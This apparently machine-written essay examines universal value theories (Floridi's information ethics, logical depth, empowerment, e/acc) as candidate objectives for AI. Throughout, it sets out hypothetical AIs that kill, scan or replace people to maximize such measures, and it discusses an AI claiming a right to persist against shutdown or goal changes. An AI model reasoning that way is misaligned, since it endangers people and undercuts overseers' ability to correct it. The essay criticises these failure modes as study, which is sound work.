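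Life is not general enough, he argues, because people also respect lifeless things. In the *Iliad*, Achilles drags Hector's corpse behind a chariot, and Apollo protests that he is outraging senseless clay. Geologists have a code that tells them not to disfigure rock faces with painted numbers. Many people who had never seen the giant Buddhas of Bamiyan thought it wrong to blow them up. One can set out the whole argument like this:

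1. Mary deserves some respect although she is not rational, so rationality is not necessary for intrinsic worth.
2. Corpses, rocks and statues deserve some respect although they are not alive, so life is not necessary either.
3. What Mary, the corpse, the rocks and the statues have in common is that they are all information objects.
4. Therefore every information object has some intrinsic worth.

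The conclusion follows only if we also assume that what all these things have in common is what gives them their worth. They might deserve respect for several unrelated reasons.

Floridi's second argument for the same conclusion adapts one from the biocentrist Paul Taylor. Taylor held that a living thing has intrinsic value because it can be benefited or harmed and because its flourishing is good. Floridi replaces "benefited or harmed" with "enhanced or damaged", so that the condition also covers statues and databases. He also replaces the goodness of a thing's flourishing with the goodness of its existence. But this assumes what the argument was supposed to show, that the existence of every object is good.

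### Himma, Brey and Capurro

Kenneth Himma (2004), in *There's something about Mary*, rejected the case for the theory on two grounds. He found Floridi's arguments insufficient and the thesis itself implausible by the standard of ordinary intuition, since few people feel that they owe anything to a speck of dust.

Floridi had anticipated this reaction and replied that the worth in question is minimal and that almost any other moral concern can override it. He added that moral sympathy has widened before, from fellow citizens to all people and then to animals, and that it is safer to include too much than too little. He also offered a test similar to Moore's, involving two Earths that are exactly alike except that on one of them somebody has destroyed a unique database. Floridi thinks the other Earth is better, perhaps only very slightly, because it contains more.

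The test is unclear because it is hard to picture a database without also picturing someone who might one day use it. The history of extending moral concern also gives little support for including everything, since slaves and animals had interests that others ignored, and nobody has shown that dust has any. Giving every object a little moral weight as a precaution is safe only if the total stays small. There are vastly more objects than people, so an agent that added up their claims could conclude that they outweighed a human life.

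Philip Brey, a more sympathetic critic, accepts in *Do We Have Moral Duties Towards Information Objects?* (2008) that Mary's case defeats the view that only humans matter. He also agrees that some lifeless things deserve respect, but he denies that a thing must have intrinsic value to deserve it. We respect a neighbour's hammer because the neighbour uses it, and a lover's gift because of what it means to the person who received it. Similarly, we may respect a rock face or an old painting for what it means to people now and in the future. Even if some objects did have intrinsic value, they might have it for different reasons, which would not extend to everything.

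Brey also objects that if things have worth simply as information objects, a human being is worth no more than a vat of toxic waste, which he considers untenable. Floridi can say that people have additional worth from some other source, but Brey points out that this source lies outside Floridi's theory.

A further difficulty is that the information in an object may depend on who is looking. The rings of a tree show its age only to someone who has the concepts of a tree, a ring and a year, and Brey sees no reason to think that a Martian would have them. Information that depends on the observer can hardly be the basis of a value the object has in itself. Floridi answers that reality consists of differences that exist whether or not anyone notices them, but Brey finds no compelling argument for this. The dispute matters in practice because an AI that divided the world into objects differently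 from people would also disagree with them about what counts as damage.

Brey suggests repairing the theory by dropping intrinsic value and basing respect for objects on their actual or potential value to persons (or animals). An AI that guarded archives for the sake of the people who might use them would lose its reason for guarding them if it sacrificed those people for the archives.

Rafael Capurro (2008), in *On Floridi's Metaphysical Foundation of Information Ecology*, goes further and denies that value is a property of things. Diamonds are worth something because people who live and trade together treat them as valuable. These people have no price themselves, and Capurro calls them "invaluable", in line with Kant's distinction between price and dignity. Floridi replied that valuing may be a matter of recognizing a worth that is already there, and asked Capurro whether he would have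 no value if nobody valued him. This is a good reply for persons, since the life of someone whom everybody despises can still go well or badly for that person, but it does not apply to a stone.

Capurro also complains that nobody could live by the four principles, since people delete computer viruses and junk mail, produce waste heat, and eventually die. In a reply that Capurro reprints, Floridi protests that his entropy has nothing to do with heat or with Shannon's formula, and asks who could be foolish enough to hold the view Capurro describes. Capurro concedes that he had misread the infosphere as something digital, but still thinks the borrowed word "entropy" is misleading.

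Floridi is right about the heat. Junk mail is harder, because a message is a thing and deleting it destroys it. His list of good properties does allow some deletion. It includes keeping records current, for which he cites an American law that removes old arrests from credit reports after seven years, and getting rid of useless redundancy. But somebody has to decide which things are useless, and Capurro's observation that all memory depends on selection still stands.

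### Does a person rank above a database?

Floridi clearly puts people at the top of his scale. He holds that human dignity deserves absolute respect, while a customer profile deserves careful attention that other concerns can override. It is harder to say what rule produces this ranking.

In 1999 Floridi argued that responsible agents have the greatest dignity because only they can both know the infosphere and improve it according to their own plans. This partly answers Brey, because the ranking comes from the theory itself. But it values people for an ability that newborn babies and people with advanced dementia lack. Floridi also counts "full-AI robots" as responsible agents, alongside humans, angels and God. An AI that knew the world better than people do and improved it more skilfully would seem to rank at least as high as they do.

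This affects whether people could correct such an AI. In Floridi's theory, a running AI is an information object and, like any other, has a claim to persist. Erasing it or overwriting its goals would count as entropy. The theory lets people override that claim for good reason, but an AI that accepted the theory and counted itself among the responsible agents could regard its own claim as equal to theirs.

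Elsewhere Floridi relies on other approaches to account for specifically human values. The 1999 paper leaves the question of what is good for human beings in particular to the study of human rights. In the later paper on the theory's scope, Floridi denies that he treats people as no more important than trees, stones or files, and explains that other levels of abstraction can deal with "more human-centred values". This reassures human readers because they already have those values. Callicott did much the same when he added older duties to the land ethic.

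Floridi (1999) applies the idea of overriding to contraception in *Does information have a moral worth in itself?*. He says that if one agrees that potential human life has less dignity than actual human life, respect for actual life can override respect for potential life. The theory can therefore guide a decision once we have a ranking, but it doesn't provide the ranking itself.

### An archive or a life

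Suppose a fire breaks out in a building that holds the only recordings of an extinct language. An AI controls a robot there, and the robot has time to carry out either the recordings or an archivist who has fainted.

Under Floridi's ranking, the AI should save the archivist, a responsible agent whose dignity calls for absolute respect. The four principles alone do not settle the choice, because the AI did not start the fire and either rescue prevents one loss while allowing another. The AI should still regard the destruction of the recordings as a real loss, even if no one would ever have listened to them.

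In a variant of this case, the AI can save the recordings by flooding the room with a gas that puts out the fire but suffocates the archivist. The principles protect people well here, because this would be killing, which breaks the first principle, and on Floridi's view no later benefit makes up for so grave a wrong.

The four principles work less well if the only way to save the archivist is to turn on sprinklers that will ruin the recordings, because the AI would then be causing entropy itself. Floridi writes that an increase in entropy is often inevitable but "never morally justified". Read strictly, this means the AI should leave the sprinklers off. Yet he also approves of acts that cause some entropy and leave the infosphere better on balance. He would surely turn the sprinklers on, because he knows that a death is worse than the loss of some recordings. An AI that had the four principles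 without this ranking would not know that. It could let the archivist die by strictly following the first principle, even if it were not maximizing anything.

Other versions of the case remain unresolved. If the archivist is in a permanent coma, like Mary, the reason for absolute respect no longer applies, and Floridi does not say how to weigh the lesser worth of a living body against that of a unique archive. "Absolute respect" also gives little guidance on how to divide a budget. Every country that pays for a national archive could have spent some of that money on ambulances, but few people think all of it should go to ambulances.

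### If the fourth principle means "maximize"

An engineer looking for an objective would probably choose the fourth principle, since it is the only one that requires increasing something. Suppose the AI's sole goal is to maximize the quantity, quality and variety of information in the infosphere.

In the burning building, the AI would now choose by estimating how rich the infosphere would be after each rescue. The archivist might write books and teach for another thirty years, or might be about to retire, while the recordings are irreplaceable. The estimate could easily favour the recordings. The AI would also no longer rule out using the gas, because killing the archivist would be one harm to weigh among others.

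The AI might also try to keep both by scanning the archivist's brain and storing the result. Floridi holds that a person *is* her information, and he uses this idea to explain why it is wrong to read someone's diary even if it contains nothing embarrassing. A maximizer could conclude from the same idea that storing a copy is as good as keeping the archivist alive. Floridi would resist this conclusion, since he thinks copying private information already damages the person it belongs to.

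Humans' higher rank would not last long either. If people matter most because they know and improve the infosphere, a maximizer will value them as a means of improvement and replace them when machines do the work better. The tiny worth of ordinary objects also adds up, and the matter in one human body could store a great many archives. The highest-scoring world would probably be full of varied, durable and well-ordered objects, with machines to look after them. People would have a place in it only if the AI's measure of quality or variety rated them above whatever else it could build from the same materials. Floridi supplies no such measure, so human survival would depend on the one the designers chose.

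An AI whose sole objective was the first principle, however, would only minimize entropy. It would have reason to stop all change, since Floridi remarks that an infosphere in which nothing ever changed would contain no evil. Living people would constantly interfere with that goal, because they eat, demolish things, forget and die.

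## Organized complexity as a universal value: Vidal and Delahaye

Floridi gives no way to measure how rich an object is. Vidal, a philosopher, and Delahaye, a computer scientist, proposed one in their 2019 chapter. They identify *organized complexity* with logical depth, which is roughly the time a computer needs to produce an object from its shortest description. They hold that organized complexity is good wherever it occurs.

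Vidal and Delahaye think the Universal Declaration of Human Rights is not universal enough, because it would give no guidance to artificial agents in a virtual world. They add that we could not use a human-centred ethics to judge whether it would be bad to destroy a newly found planet full of life. They suggest that the growth of organized complexity could replace human happiness as the utility function in a utilitarian theory. An engineer could easily read this as an objective for a machine, although they do not design one.

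### Why not energy or bits?

Some earlier attempts at a universal ethics relied on energy. Vidal and Delahaye trace one of them, *thermoethics*, to the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald's 1912 book on the "energetic imperative". Under thermoethics, agents should make the most of free energy (the energy available to do work) and avoid unnecessary waste and disorder. Another approach could use *emergy* (with an "m"), a concept from systems ecology in which a thing is valued by the solar energy that went into making it.

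Vidal and Delahaye regard thermoethics as underexplored, but they don't think energy can measure complexity. Producing an ingot of aluminium takes a lot of energy, but the ingot is simple. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson measured a system's complexity by its rate of energy flow per unit of mass. No energy flows through a painting or a sculpture, so both would score zero. A modern chip also does far more computation than one from forty years ago with the same energy. In Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which cells on a grid switch on and off by fixed rules, complex patterns grow although energy plays no part.

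Vidal and Delahaye reject raw information content as the measure of value because random noise has the most. Logical depth and emergy both measure an object's value by what went into making it, but logical depth counts only the computation that no shortcut could have avoided.

### Three imperatives

The first imperative is to *preserve* organized complexity, because it took time and effort to appear. This imperative covers species, monuments and computer files. It matters most for rare things, since destroying one of a hundred copies of a book is less serious than destroying the last. Vidal and Delahaye allow that one can preserve a thing's function instead of its structure. Nobody misses vacuum-tube computers, because newer computers can do everything they did.

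The second imperative is to *augment* organized complexity by creating new things. The third is to *recursively promote* whatever preserves and augments it. A mathematician who finds a theorem adds some organized complexity to the world. Writing a book about the theorem makes it less likely to be lost, founding a library protects the book, and helping a government that funds libraries through taxes protects the library. A stable climate and a library's security system are valuable for the same reason, though the security system is not very complex itself.

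The third imperative would give an AI a strong reason to look after people as long as people write most of the books and build the libraries. That reason is instrumental. If machines did that work better, it would weaken, and the point about vacuum tubes would apply to people too.

### Is killing bad because it destroys depth?

Vidal and Delahaye argue that genes, learning and experience make every human being a unique construction. They think the depth of this construction is clearly very high, although nobody knows how to measure it exactly, so killing a person is bad. Hurting people is also bad, because it makes them less effective or damages their structure. They add that a killing is equally bad whether or not anyone intended it, since intention affects only how much blame the killer deserves. An AI that held this view would therefore have to count deaths it caused as a side effect.

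Bennett had used a similar argument in 2013 to explain why a nuclear weapon can be complex without being good. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima destroyed private thoughts and relationships that nobody could recover, even in principle, from the rubble or from survivors' memories. Bennett said that a similar loss occurs on a smaller scale whenever anyone dies, though friends' memories and the person's deeds usually preserve much of what would otherwise be lost.

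The conclusion is right, but depth is a poor reason for it. If memories and records reduce the loss, then killing someone who kept a thorough diary is less bad. Death also leaves much of a body's structure in place at first. Bennett's *Complexity in the Universe* lists a dead body among complex objects. When asked about bacteria that had just died, Bennett said they would probably still be pretty deep, and would become shallow only after decaying into carbon dioxide, water and so on. An AI that killed people and froze them might therefore lose little of what it valued.

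Even a fragment can be deep. *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* gives the example of a single DNA molecule, which contains evidence of the biosphere's long history. A drop of a person's blood would preserve that evidence but not their memories, which an AI could save by scanning the brain first.

### Five ways to add up depth

An agent that values logical depth (LD) also has to decide how to total it. Vidal and Delahaye divide the universe into components C₁, …, Cₙ, which might be humans, countries or galaxies, and list five quantities that one could maximize.

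To compare them, suppose the components are *n* = 8 billion people, each of depth D. Suppose also that these people are so similar that a short, fast program could turn a description of one into a description of any other.

| Rule | Quantity to maximize | Score with *n* similar people | Score if one survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union ("global") | LD(C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ) | About D | D |
| Sum ("additive") | LD(C₁) + LD(C₂) + … + LD(Cₙ) | *n*D | D |
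| Minimum ("egalitarian") | min(LD(C₁), LD(C₂), …, LD(Cₙ)) | About D | D |
| Maximum ("elitist") | max(LD(C₁), LD(C₂), …, LD(Cₙ)) | About D | D |
| Product ("Nashian") | LD(C₁) × LD(C₂) × … × LD(Cₙ) | About Dⁿ | D |

The plus signs in the union rule mean that the agent combines the components into one large object and measures that object's depth. Under three of the five rules, a single survivor scores about as well as eight billion people.

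The union rule treats people like books in a library, where a second copy adds almost nothing. Bennett saw this problem and wanted to believe that many people's happiness is worth more than many copies of a good book. He answered that people's experiences overlap very little, and quoted the Jerusalem Talmud, which compares destroying one life to destroying a world. When someone asked whether each tree was also unique, which would mean beavers do a lot of evil by felling them, he guessed that individuality fades somewhere below humans and above bacteria.

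Differences between people's lives do not by themselves add depth. Two random strings have nothing in common, yet a disk that holds both is as shallow as a disk that holds one. Different lives add depth only if computing all of them takes longer than computing one, and that depends on the computer. Billions of different lives could add a great deal of depth if the computer performs one step at a time, because it must compute each life in turn, but a computer that can simulate them all in parallel needs hardly any more time for billions than for one.

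Bennett discussed this choice of computer after finding a beer-can tab on the ground outside a conference hotel. He remarked that the tab was so unlikely to exist without biological evolution that it probably made the ground nearly as deep as the civilization that produced the beer. On a parallel computer, he explained, civilization is deeper than the tab only to the extent that it contains things a beer-can-producing society would be unlikely to produce. By that measure, an AI could kill nearly everyone and barely reduce the depth of the whole, even if each victim was unique.

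Under the sum rule, the number of people does matter, because each death lowers the total by D. But the rule also counts people's shared history again for each person, so a clone is worth as much as someone new. If the AI may choose the components, it can get a higher total from smaller ones. Bennett considers one bacterium only slightly less complex than a whole bottle of its descendants. Vats of bacteria, or millions of disks that each hold the same deep string, would therefore probably score higher than people made from the same amount of matter.

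Under the minimum rule, an AI would focus on whoever had the least depth. It might teach and heal that person, but killing them would also raise the minimum. If stones counted as components, it would work on stones first. Under the maximum rule, only the deepest person would count, and everyone else would matter only for the help they gave that person.

The product rule, which Vidal and Delahaye present as a compromise between the minimum and the maximum, protects the weak better than the sum does, because for a fixed total the product is largest when all the components are equal. But when the number of people can change, the effect of adding a person depends on an arbitrary choice of unit. If each person has a depth of 1,000, adding one more multiplies the score by 1,000. If the unit is ten thousand times as large, each person has a depth of 0.1, and adding one more cuts the score by 90%.

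Vidal and Delahaye see arguments for each rule and do not choose between them. A moral theory can leave that choice open, but someone building an AI has to make it, and it largely determines whether most people matter to the AI.

Vidal and Heylighen, in *Ethics and Complexity*, call the general problem *suboptimization*, meaning that what is best for a part is usually not best for the whole. Unrestrained growth is good for a cell, for instance, but it gives the body a tumour. They suggest that ethics should reconcile the values of the whole with those of its parts. An AI that maximized the depth of the union would not do this, because it would give the parts no separate weight. Vidal and Heylighen also criticize consequentialist theories for relying on a single overall criterion of goodness, and the same objection applies to using depth as a utility function.

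### Equality, dictatorship and happiness

Vidal and Delahaye concede that a strict application of their ethics seems to make a genius worth more than an average person. They defend equality on political grounds, arguing that denying the equal value of all lives would create serious social and political difficulties, and that equal rights seem most compatible with democracy and so with "global social efficiency". This argument supports equal rights because they work well, so an AI that could run an efficient society without them would not have this reason to grant them.

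They give a similar answer when comparing a dictatorship with a democracy of about the same complexity. The choice depends on which will produce more complexity in future. If totalitarian societies turned out to be better at preserving and creating it, they "should be preferred". Vidal and Delahaye believe the opposite is true, because diversity, art and science do better in democracies. That seems right about human dictatorships, but it is weak evidence about an AI that could control people without making them less inventive.

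Vidal and Delahaye also consider whether even a murderer deserves respect for being biologically complex. They answer that the three imperatives work together, and that preserving is sometimes less important than augmenting or promoting. They conclude that society should restrain the murderer, but that execution would destroy another complex structure. The conclusion is humane, but the reasoning makes the duty to preserve people one consideration among several. Floridi, by contrast, held that no later benefit could redeem a grave wrong. An AI that followed Vidal and Delahaye could decide that some people stood in the way of greater complexity and that preserving them mattered less.

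Happiness has no independent value in this theory. Pleasure and pain evolved to help organisms survive and reproduce, which preserves their organized complexity. Vidal and Delahaye still see many reasons to promote happiness, since stress makes animals less fit to reproduce and happy people tend to build richer relationships and surroundings. These reasons apply only where happiness promotes organized complexity. If an AI found that anxious people wrote deeper symphonies, the theory would give it a reason to keep them anxious.

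They also accept that erasing redundant copies may be all right, and that good management sometimes requires deleting data that are easy to reconstruct. Nineteenth-century mathematicians did important work by building large tables of prime numbers, but computers now generate primes so quickly that the tables only take up space. Vidal and Delahaye caution that spare copies can be useful in unforeseen ways, so it may be best to destroy nothing. Without that caution, an AI that had scanned someone in enough detail to rebuild them could regard the living person as an easily reconstructed copy.

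Vidal and Delahaye accept that an agent could only approximate depth, and that it is unclear where an object's history begins. A person's history could start at birth, at a parent's birth, at the origin of life or at the origin of the universe. If it starts at birth, an old person probably outranks a baby. If it starts at the origin of life, a person and a mosquito share most of their history, so the difference between them may be small.

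Their reply to an objection about taste is more persuasive. The objection is that people often enjoy an airport novel more than a prize-winning one, which suggests that they don't value complexity. Vidal and Delahaye reply that someone who had to destroy the last copy of one of the two might still keep the prize-winner. This is good evidence that people care about preserving difficult and original work, but not that they care about it more than they care about one another.

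### Could a machine raise depth without people?

Bennett's slow growth law may seem to protect people, because it implies that nobody can quickly replace what evolution and culture took so long to produce. Vidal and Delahaye say the law could have refuted the theory of spontaneous generation in advance, since complex living things would be extremely unlikely to appear from lifeless matter within a few days.

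The law follows from the definition of depth. An object is shallow if some fast program with little redundancy produces it. If a fast process with a short description turns a shallow object into a second one, joining the first object's program to the description of the process gives a fast program for the second object. This program also has little redundancy, so the second object is shallow too. Adding coin flips rarely makes the result deep, because one can write the flips into the program, and they are very unlikely to be compressible.

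An AI that destroyed every living thing and every record therefore could not quickly restore their depth from simple materials. But the law limits only how fast depth can grow, so it does not prevent an AI from destroying deep objects or copying them. One bacterium is nearly as deep as a bottle of its descendants, so an AI could preserve much of the depth of life on Earth by storing samples.

The law also allows depth to grow slowly, without anything alive producing it. The growth is slow when measured in steps of computation rather than years, and an ordinary processor running at three billion cycles a second completes about 10¹⁷ cycles a year. A machine could run a long calculation that has no shortcut, store the result and continue from there. The machine might not even need to be large. Bennett argues that if certain strong methods of generating pseudorandom numbers exist, a computer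 can produce deep objects using memory that grows far more slowly than their depth.

The machine does have to run the calculation. Bennett calls an object *ambitious* if it makes a computer run a long computation that eventually ends. A short program that would run for a thousand years is ambitious, but it can still be shallow, because it contains no evidence that anyone has run it. An AI that maximized depth would therefore need computers to run such programs and storage for their output.

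One such object is the Bitcoin blockchain, the shared record of transactions in that currency, which Vidal and Delahaye credit with great logical depth. Computers on the network make enormous numbers of guesses to find values that meet a rare numerical condition, and the record of successful guesses is evidence of that work. Vidal and Delahaye take this as a concrete link between depth and intrinsic value. It looks more like a counterexample, since few people would think the guesses worth making if nobody used the currency.

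Under the union rule, the highest-scoring world would probably contain a vault of genomes, books and brain scans, along with machines that endlessly run and store long computations. An AI would keep people alive only while they produced depth that it could not produce itself with fewer resources. It might keep many people at first, because human culture is a rich source of new structures and the AI might not know which calculations lack shortcuts. But a symphony would score no higher for depth than an equally long calculation that nobody will ever read.

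### Deep information

The physician Solis (2022) proposed a related ethics in *Complex-Information Ethics Theory*, published in the *Journal of Big History*. The theory's directive is to perpetuate and enhance "net positive" things and processes that contain deep information. Solis uses "deep" to mean organized in many layers, such as atoms in molecules, molecules in cells, and cells in animals, rather than logically deep.

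Solis gives intrinsic value only to complex systems, which he says have many interacting parts without central control, need a flow of energy, and organize and regulate themselves. A living forest meets these criteria, but a novel or a microprocessor does not and has value only because of what it means or does for someone. He objects that such artifacts count as complex by logical depth only if one includes the information in the people who made them, and that an alien who found a painting would see only a canvas with pigment on it.

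This removes the incentive to fill the world with stored calculations, because a disk full of data does not organize itself. But a self-maintaining society of machines could have every feature on the list. Solis argues that complex systems are good in themselves because without them there would be no moral agents and so no ethics. However, we normally call something instrumentally good if it is valuable because it is needed for something else, and machines capable of moral decisions could be the moral agents just as well as people could.

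The words "net positive" create a further risk. Solis uses them to exclude complex systems that needlessly harm others, and simpler systems, such as malaria parasites, that seriously harm more complex ones. He also remarks that the Earth did fine without humans and in many ways did better. An AI that agreed, and that ranked the biosphere above humanity, could exclude humans on the same grounds as the parasites. Solis would not, since he counts human misery as a reason to get rid of malaria, but he leaves the full calculation for later work.

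### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that wants technology, especially AI, to advance as fast as possible. Two of its founders, Jezos and bayeslord (2022), offered what they call a "physics-first view" of its principles in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Both names are pseudonyms, and Beff Jezos is the physicist and company founder Guillaume Verdon.

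Accelerationists begin with *dissipative adaptation*, an idea from the physicist Jeremy England. On this account, life emerged because matter far from equilibrium rearranges itself to extract energy from its surroundings and so preserve itself. Thermoethics also starts from free energy, but under it, agents should use energy sparingly, whereas accelerationists welcome a civilization that captures and uses ever more of it.

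Even if England's physics is right, it describes which structures tend to form, not which ones ought to. Cancers and wildfires also extract energy from their surroundings. The appeal to physics gives no reason to favor humans, either. If machines captured more energy than people, an agent that valued energy capture for its own sake would prefer the machines.

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* states the outlook of a movement whose founders also care about other things. According to a reader's comment on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, Jezos does not expect an AI to kill everyone, because a world with less consciousness would have lower value. The commenter thinks the real disagreement with people who fear AI is over whether markets will keep it aligned with human interests. Consciousness is a more promising thing to value than energy capture, but the reason to value it has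 to come from somewhere other than thermodynamics. Valuing consciousness would also protect humans only if the AI could not create more of it by replacing them.

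## Measures tied to people: depth relative to human history, and empowerment

None of the measures discussed so far is defined in terms of people, so an AI that maximized one of them would keep humans only if they happened to score well. Two proposed measures do include humans. One counts only the logical depth of a future that is due to human history. The other, *empowerment*, measures how much someone can influence what they will later observe.

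### Depth relative to human history

The proposal about depth comes from *Use logical depth relative to human history as objective function for superintelligence*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss the risks of AI. The post considers what goal to give an all-powerful machine in order to avoid an end to human history, in which everyone dies and no memory of them survives.

Let u be a description of the universe at some future time, and h a description of humanity when the machine starts, including human DNA, brains, culture and technology. D(u) is the logical depth of u. D(u/h) is its relative depth, roughly the time a computer needs to produce u from a short description when it is also given h. If the future continues human history, having h saves the computer much of this time, so D(u/h) is well below D(u). The two are about equal if the machine has ignored humanity, because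 h then doesn't help.

The author tried three formulas in turn:

1. D(u/h) / D(u). The author thought this would severely punish computation that did not depend on human history.
2. (D(h) + D(u/h)) / D(u). This adds the depth that humanity has already reached, to give credit for building on it.
3. D(u) − D(u/h). This is the amount of computation that knowing h saves.

Some invented numbers show how the formulas behave. Suppose that D(h) is 100.

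| Future | D(u) | D(u/h) | D(u/h) / D(u) | (D(h) + D(u/h)) / D(u) | D(u) − D(u/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human history continues | 150 | 50 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 100 |
| Machines start afresh and use nothing human | 150 | 150 | 1.00 | 1.67 | 0 |
| The universe is almost blank | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 101 | 0 |
| Only a sealed archive of h remains | 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 99 |

Both ratios rank the continuation of human history below a future that uses nothing human, which is the opposite of what the author wanted. The author noticed during the discussion that the ratios were wrong and considered minimizing D(u/h) alone, but saw that this might reduce the globe to something shallow. Subtracting D(u/h) from D(u) avoids that problem.

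However, the subtraction does not reward keeping human history going. By the author's rough estimate, knowing h can save at most about D(h) of computation. An archive that stores h and does nothing already saves nearly that much, so another thousand years of human life would add almost nothing to the score. One commenter asked why the machine could not scan everyone's brain, lock the data in a secure facility and kill the living. The author replied that starting again without humanity's achievements would score badly, but also compared safe storage to freezing the ill until someone finds a cure, and said that such storage would still count as maintaining human existence.

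### Human cogs and human-shaped codes

A commenter called Manfred looked for futures that would score well but be terrible. In one, people serve as the parts of a giant computer. Its results would be deep, but the people would probably dislike being used this way. The author replied that the depth would not particularly depend on the parts being human, so the score would hardly rise. A world in which everyone made ever more elaborate art about the human condition would score higher, because human experience would be an essential input. Manfred saw no reason why the two worlds should differ predictably in depth at the level of physics, since the computer made of people looks simple only if you ignore the details of their bodies and brains.

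Manfred also suggested that the machine could store the results of long calculations in human-shaped objects, as tiny differences from a human blueprint. His example was a one-time pad, a cipher that combines a message with a random key of the same length. Without the key, the combination looks like noise, which is shallow. With the key, which is part of h, one can recover a message that took a very long time to compute. D(u/h) is then high while D(u) is low, so both ratios can become enormous. This works only if no other copy of the key survives, because otherwise u would contain the key and D(u) would be high too. The ratios could therefore give the machine a reason to erase human records. Subtraction removes this incentive because it gives such objects a negative score.

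The author conceded that our favourite futures would probably score well but not highest, and defended the weaker claim that the machine "would not be an existential threat". One reason was that D(u) is so hard to compute that the machine would get bogged down. Another commenter answered that any hard-to-optimize goal has this advantage, and asked how the formula would rank a world where he stubs his toe a minute from now against one where he doesn't.

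The author thought this missed the point, since humanity survives even though people stub their toes all the time. But the commenter had chosen a small example because it is an easier test. To keep humanity alive, a formula has to rank survival above everything else a powerful machine could think of, which is harder than ranking two nearly identical worlds. If a formula cannot rank those two worlds, nobody can test it on a weak machine first. The commenter added that people might produce the most depth when they are in pain, in which case the machine would torture them.

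After the author settled on D(u) − D(u/h), one reader pictured people lying drugged in pods while screens fed them carefully chosen information, because human freedom would be inefficient. The reader also asked why someone who had already written down h wouldn't just order the machine to preserve it. The author answered that h can include anything that might matter, so nobody has to work out what is essential to humanity. But a direct order to preserve h would have the same advantage.

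### Empowerment, with and without a wall

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, begin by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes even if they have no bottle to open, because it is good to be prepared. Empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005, puts a number on this kind of preparedness. It is the *channel capacity* from an agent's actions to its later observations, meaning the most information that the agent's choice of actions could carry into what it observes afterwards. For an agent in state r,

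E(r) = max I(A; S | r), taken over all distributions p(a).

Here A is a sequence of actions and S is what the agent observes after the last one. The mutual information I(A; S | r) is the number of bits by which knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the observation. The maximum is over all probability distributions p(a) on action sequences. If the world is deterministic, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can bring about.

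In a simple example, an agent on a five-by-five grid observes only its own position. Each turn it can stay put or move one square north, south, east or west. From the centre it can reach 13 squares within two turns, so its empowerment is log₂ 13, or about 3.7 bits. A wall that runs the length of the grid just east of the agent cuts off four of those squares, and the remaining nine give about 3.2 bits. In a corner of the open grid the agent can reach six squares, which gives about 2.6 bits. If walls surround it, only one outcome is possible and its empowerment is zero. It is also zero if a wind blows the agent around at random whatever it does.

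Salge and colleagues show a larger example, a ten-by-ten maze in which the agent looks five turns ahead. Its empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits, where it can reach 11 squares, to 5.52 bits, where it can reach about 46.

Empowerment counts what an agent could do, whether or not it does it. Being able to jump off a cliff adds to an agent's empowerment, but an agent that maximizes its own empowerment would not jump if it would then be stuck at the bottom. Death reduces empowerment to zero, so such an agent will try to stay alive without being told to. The measure also depends on how many turns ahead the agent looks, so an agent that looks two turns ahead takes no account of a wall three squares away.

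### A replacement for Asimov's laws

Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics require a robot to protect humans from harm, to obey their orders and to preserve itself, in that order of priority. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, argued that present-day robots cannot follow such laws, because words like "harm" are ambiguous even to lawyers. They proposed that a robot should try to keep three kinds of empowerment high instead:

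- *Human empowerment* runs from a person's actions to that person's observations. It gives the robot a reason to protect people and keep out of their way.
- *Robot empowerment* runs from the robot's actions to its own observations. It gives the robot a reason to preserve itself.
- *Human-to-robot transfer empowerment* runs from a person's actions to the robot's observations. It gives the robot a reason to stay where people can influence it and to respond to them reliably.

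Salge and Polani did not regard these as a complete ethics, and they expected a robot to have some other main job. Most of their evidence consists of simulations. In one, a laser barrier blocks a person's way through a room, but the robot can stand in the beam unharmed. They calculated the person's empowerment for each position the robot could take. It was highest where the robot blocked the beam and let the person past, and low right next to the person, where the robot was in the way. The calculation did not depend on whether the person wanted to cross, so the robot would block the beam even for someone who did not.

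Another simulation bears on whether people could correct an AI. The robot shuts down whenever a person comes within a fixed distance. Its own empowerment vanishes inside that distance, so a robot that maximized only its own empowerment would avoid people. Transfer empowerment rises around the same distance, because a person there can stop the robot by taking a step. Salge and Polani explain that control over the robot's position is a limited resource, so the robot loses whatever control the person gains. Whether the robot stays close enough for a person to shut it down would then depend on how its designers weigh the two kinds of empowerment.

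Transfer empowerment is also a loose substitute for obedience. It rises with any consistent response, so a robot that always did the opposite of what people told it would score as well as an obedient one, although people could learn to reverse their orders.

Christian Guckelsberger, Salge and Simon Colton tried a weighted combination in a dungeon game, where a computer-controlled companion and a player face two enemies. The companion first got itself out of danger, which let the player take a minor wound. It then rescued the player and finally dealt with its own attacker. Salge and Polani thought a player might reasonably prefer this, since a companion that survives can help again. In another version, the player could kill the companion with an arrow, and the companion stayed out of the line of fire until the researchers made it assume the player was friendly.

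It is hard to say how much weight each kind of empowerment should get. If human empowerment always came first, the slightest gain in it would override everything else. Salge and Polani conjecture that a robot that looked far enough ahead could maximize only human empowerment, because it would predict that people will need working, responsive robots. They give the example of a robot that scratches one person to prevent the destruction of every robot on Earth. Most people would accept a scratch, but the same reasoning could justify a serious injury if the robot predicted a large enough benefit.

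A robot that looks only a short way ahead has the opposite fault. It would object to an environmental law that restricts people now but benefits them decades later. Salge and Polani therefore think the measure is best suited to preventing immediate obstruction and harm.

### Helping people without knowing their goals

An assistant that raises a person's empowerment doesn't have to guess what the person wants. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, tested this in a grid where heavy blocks surround a simulated person who is trying to reach a goal. The assistant can move the blocks but can't see the goal. In 100 trials with the person in the centre, an assistant that maximized the person's empowerment always succeeded, and the person took 4.8 steps on average. An assistant that inferred the goal from the person's movements also always succeeded when it had two candidate goals and one was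 right, and the person took 2.6 steps. Its success rate fell to 55% when the true goal was not among the two candidates, and to 50% when it had to consider every square. It sometimes put a block on the true goal, and the person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence about the goal.

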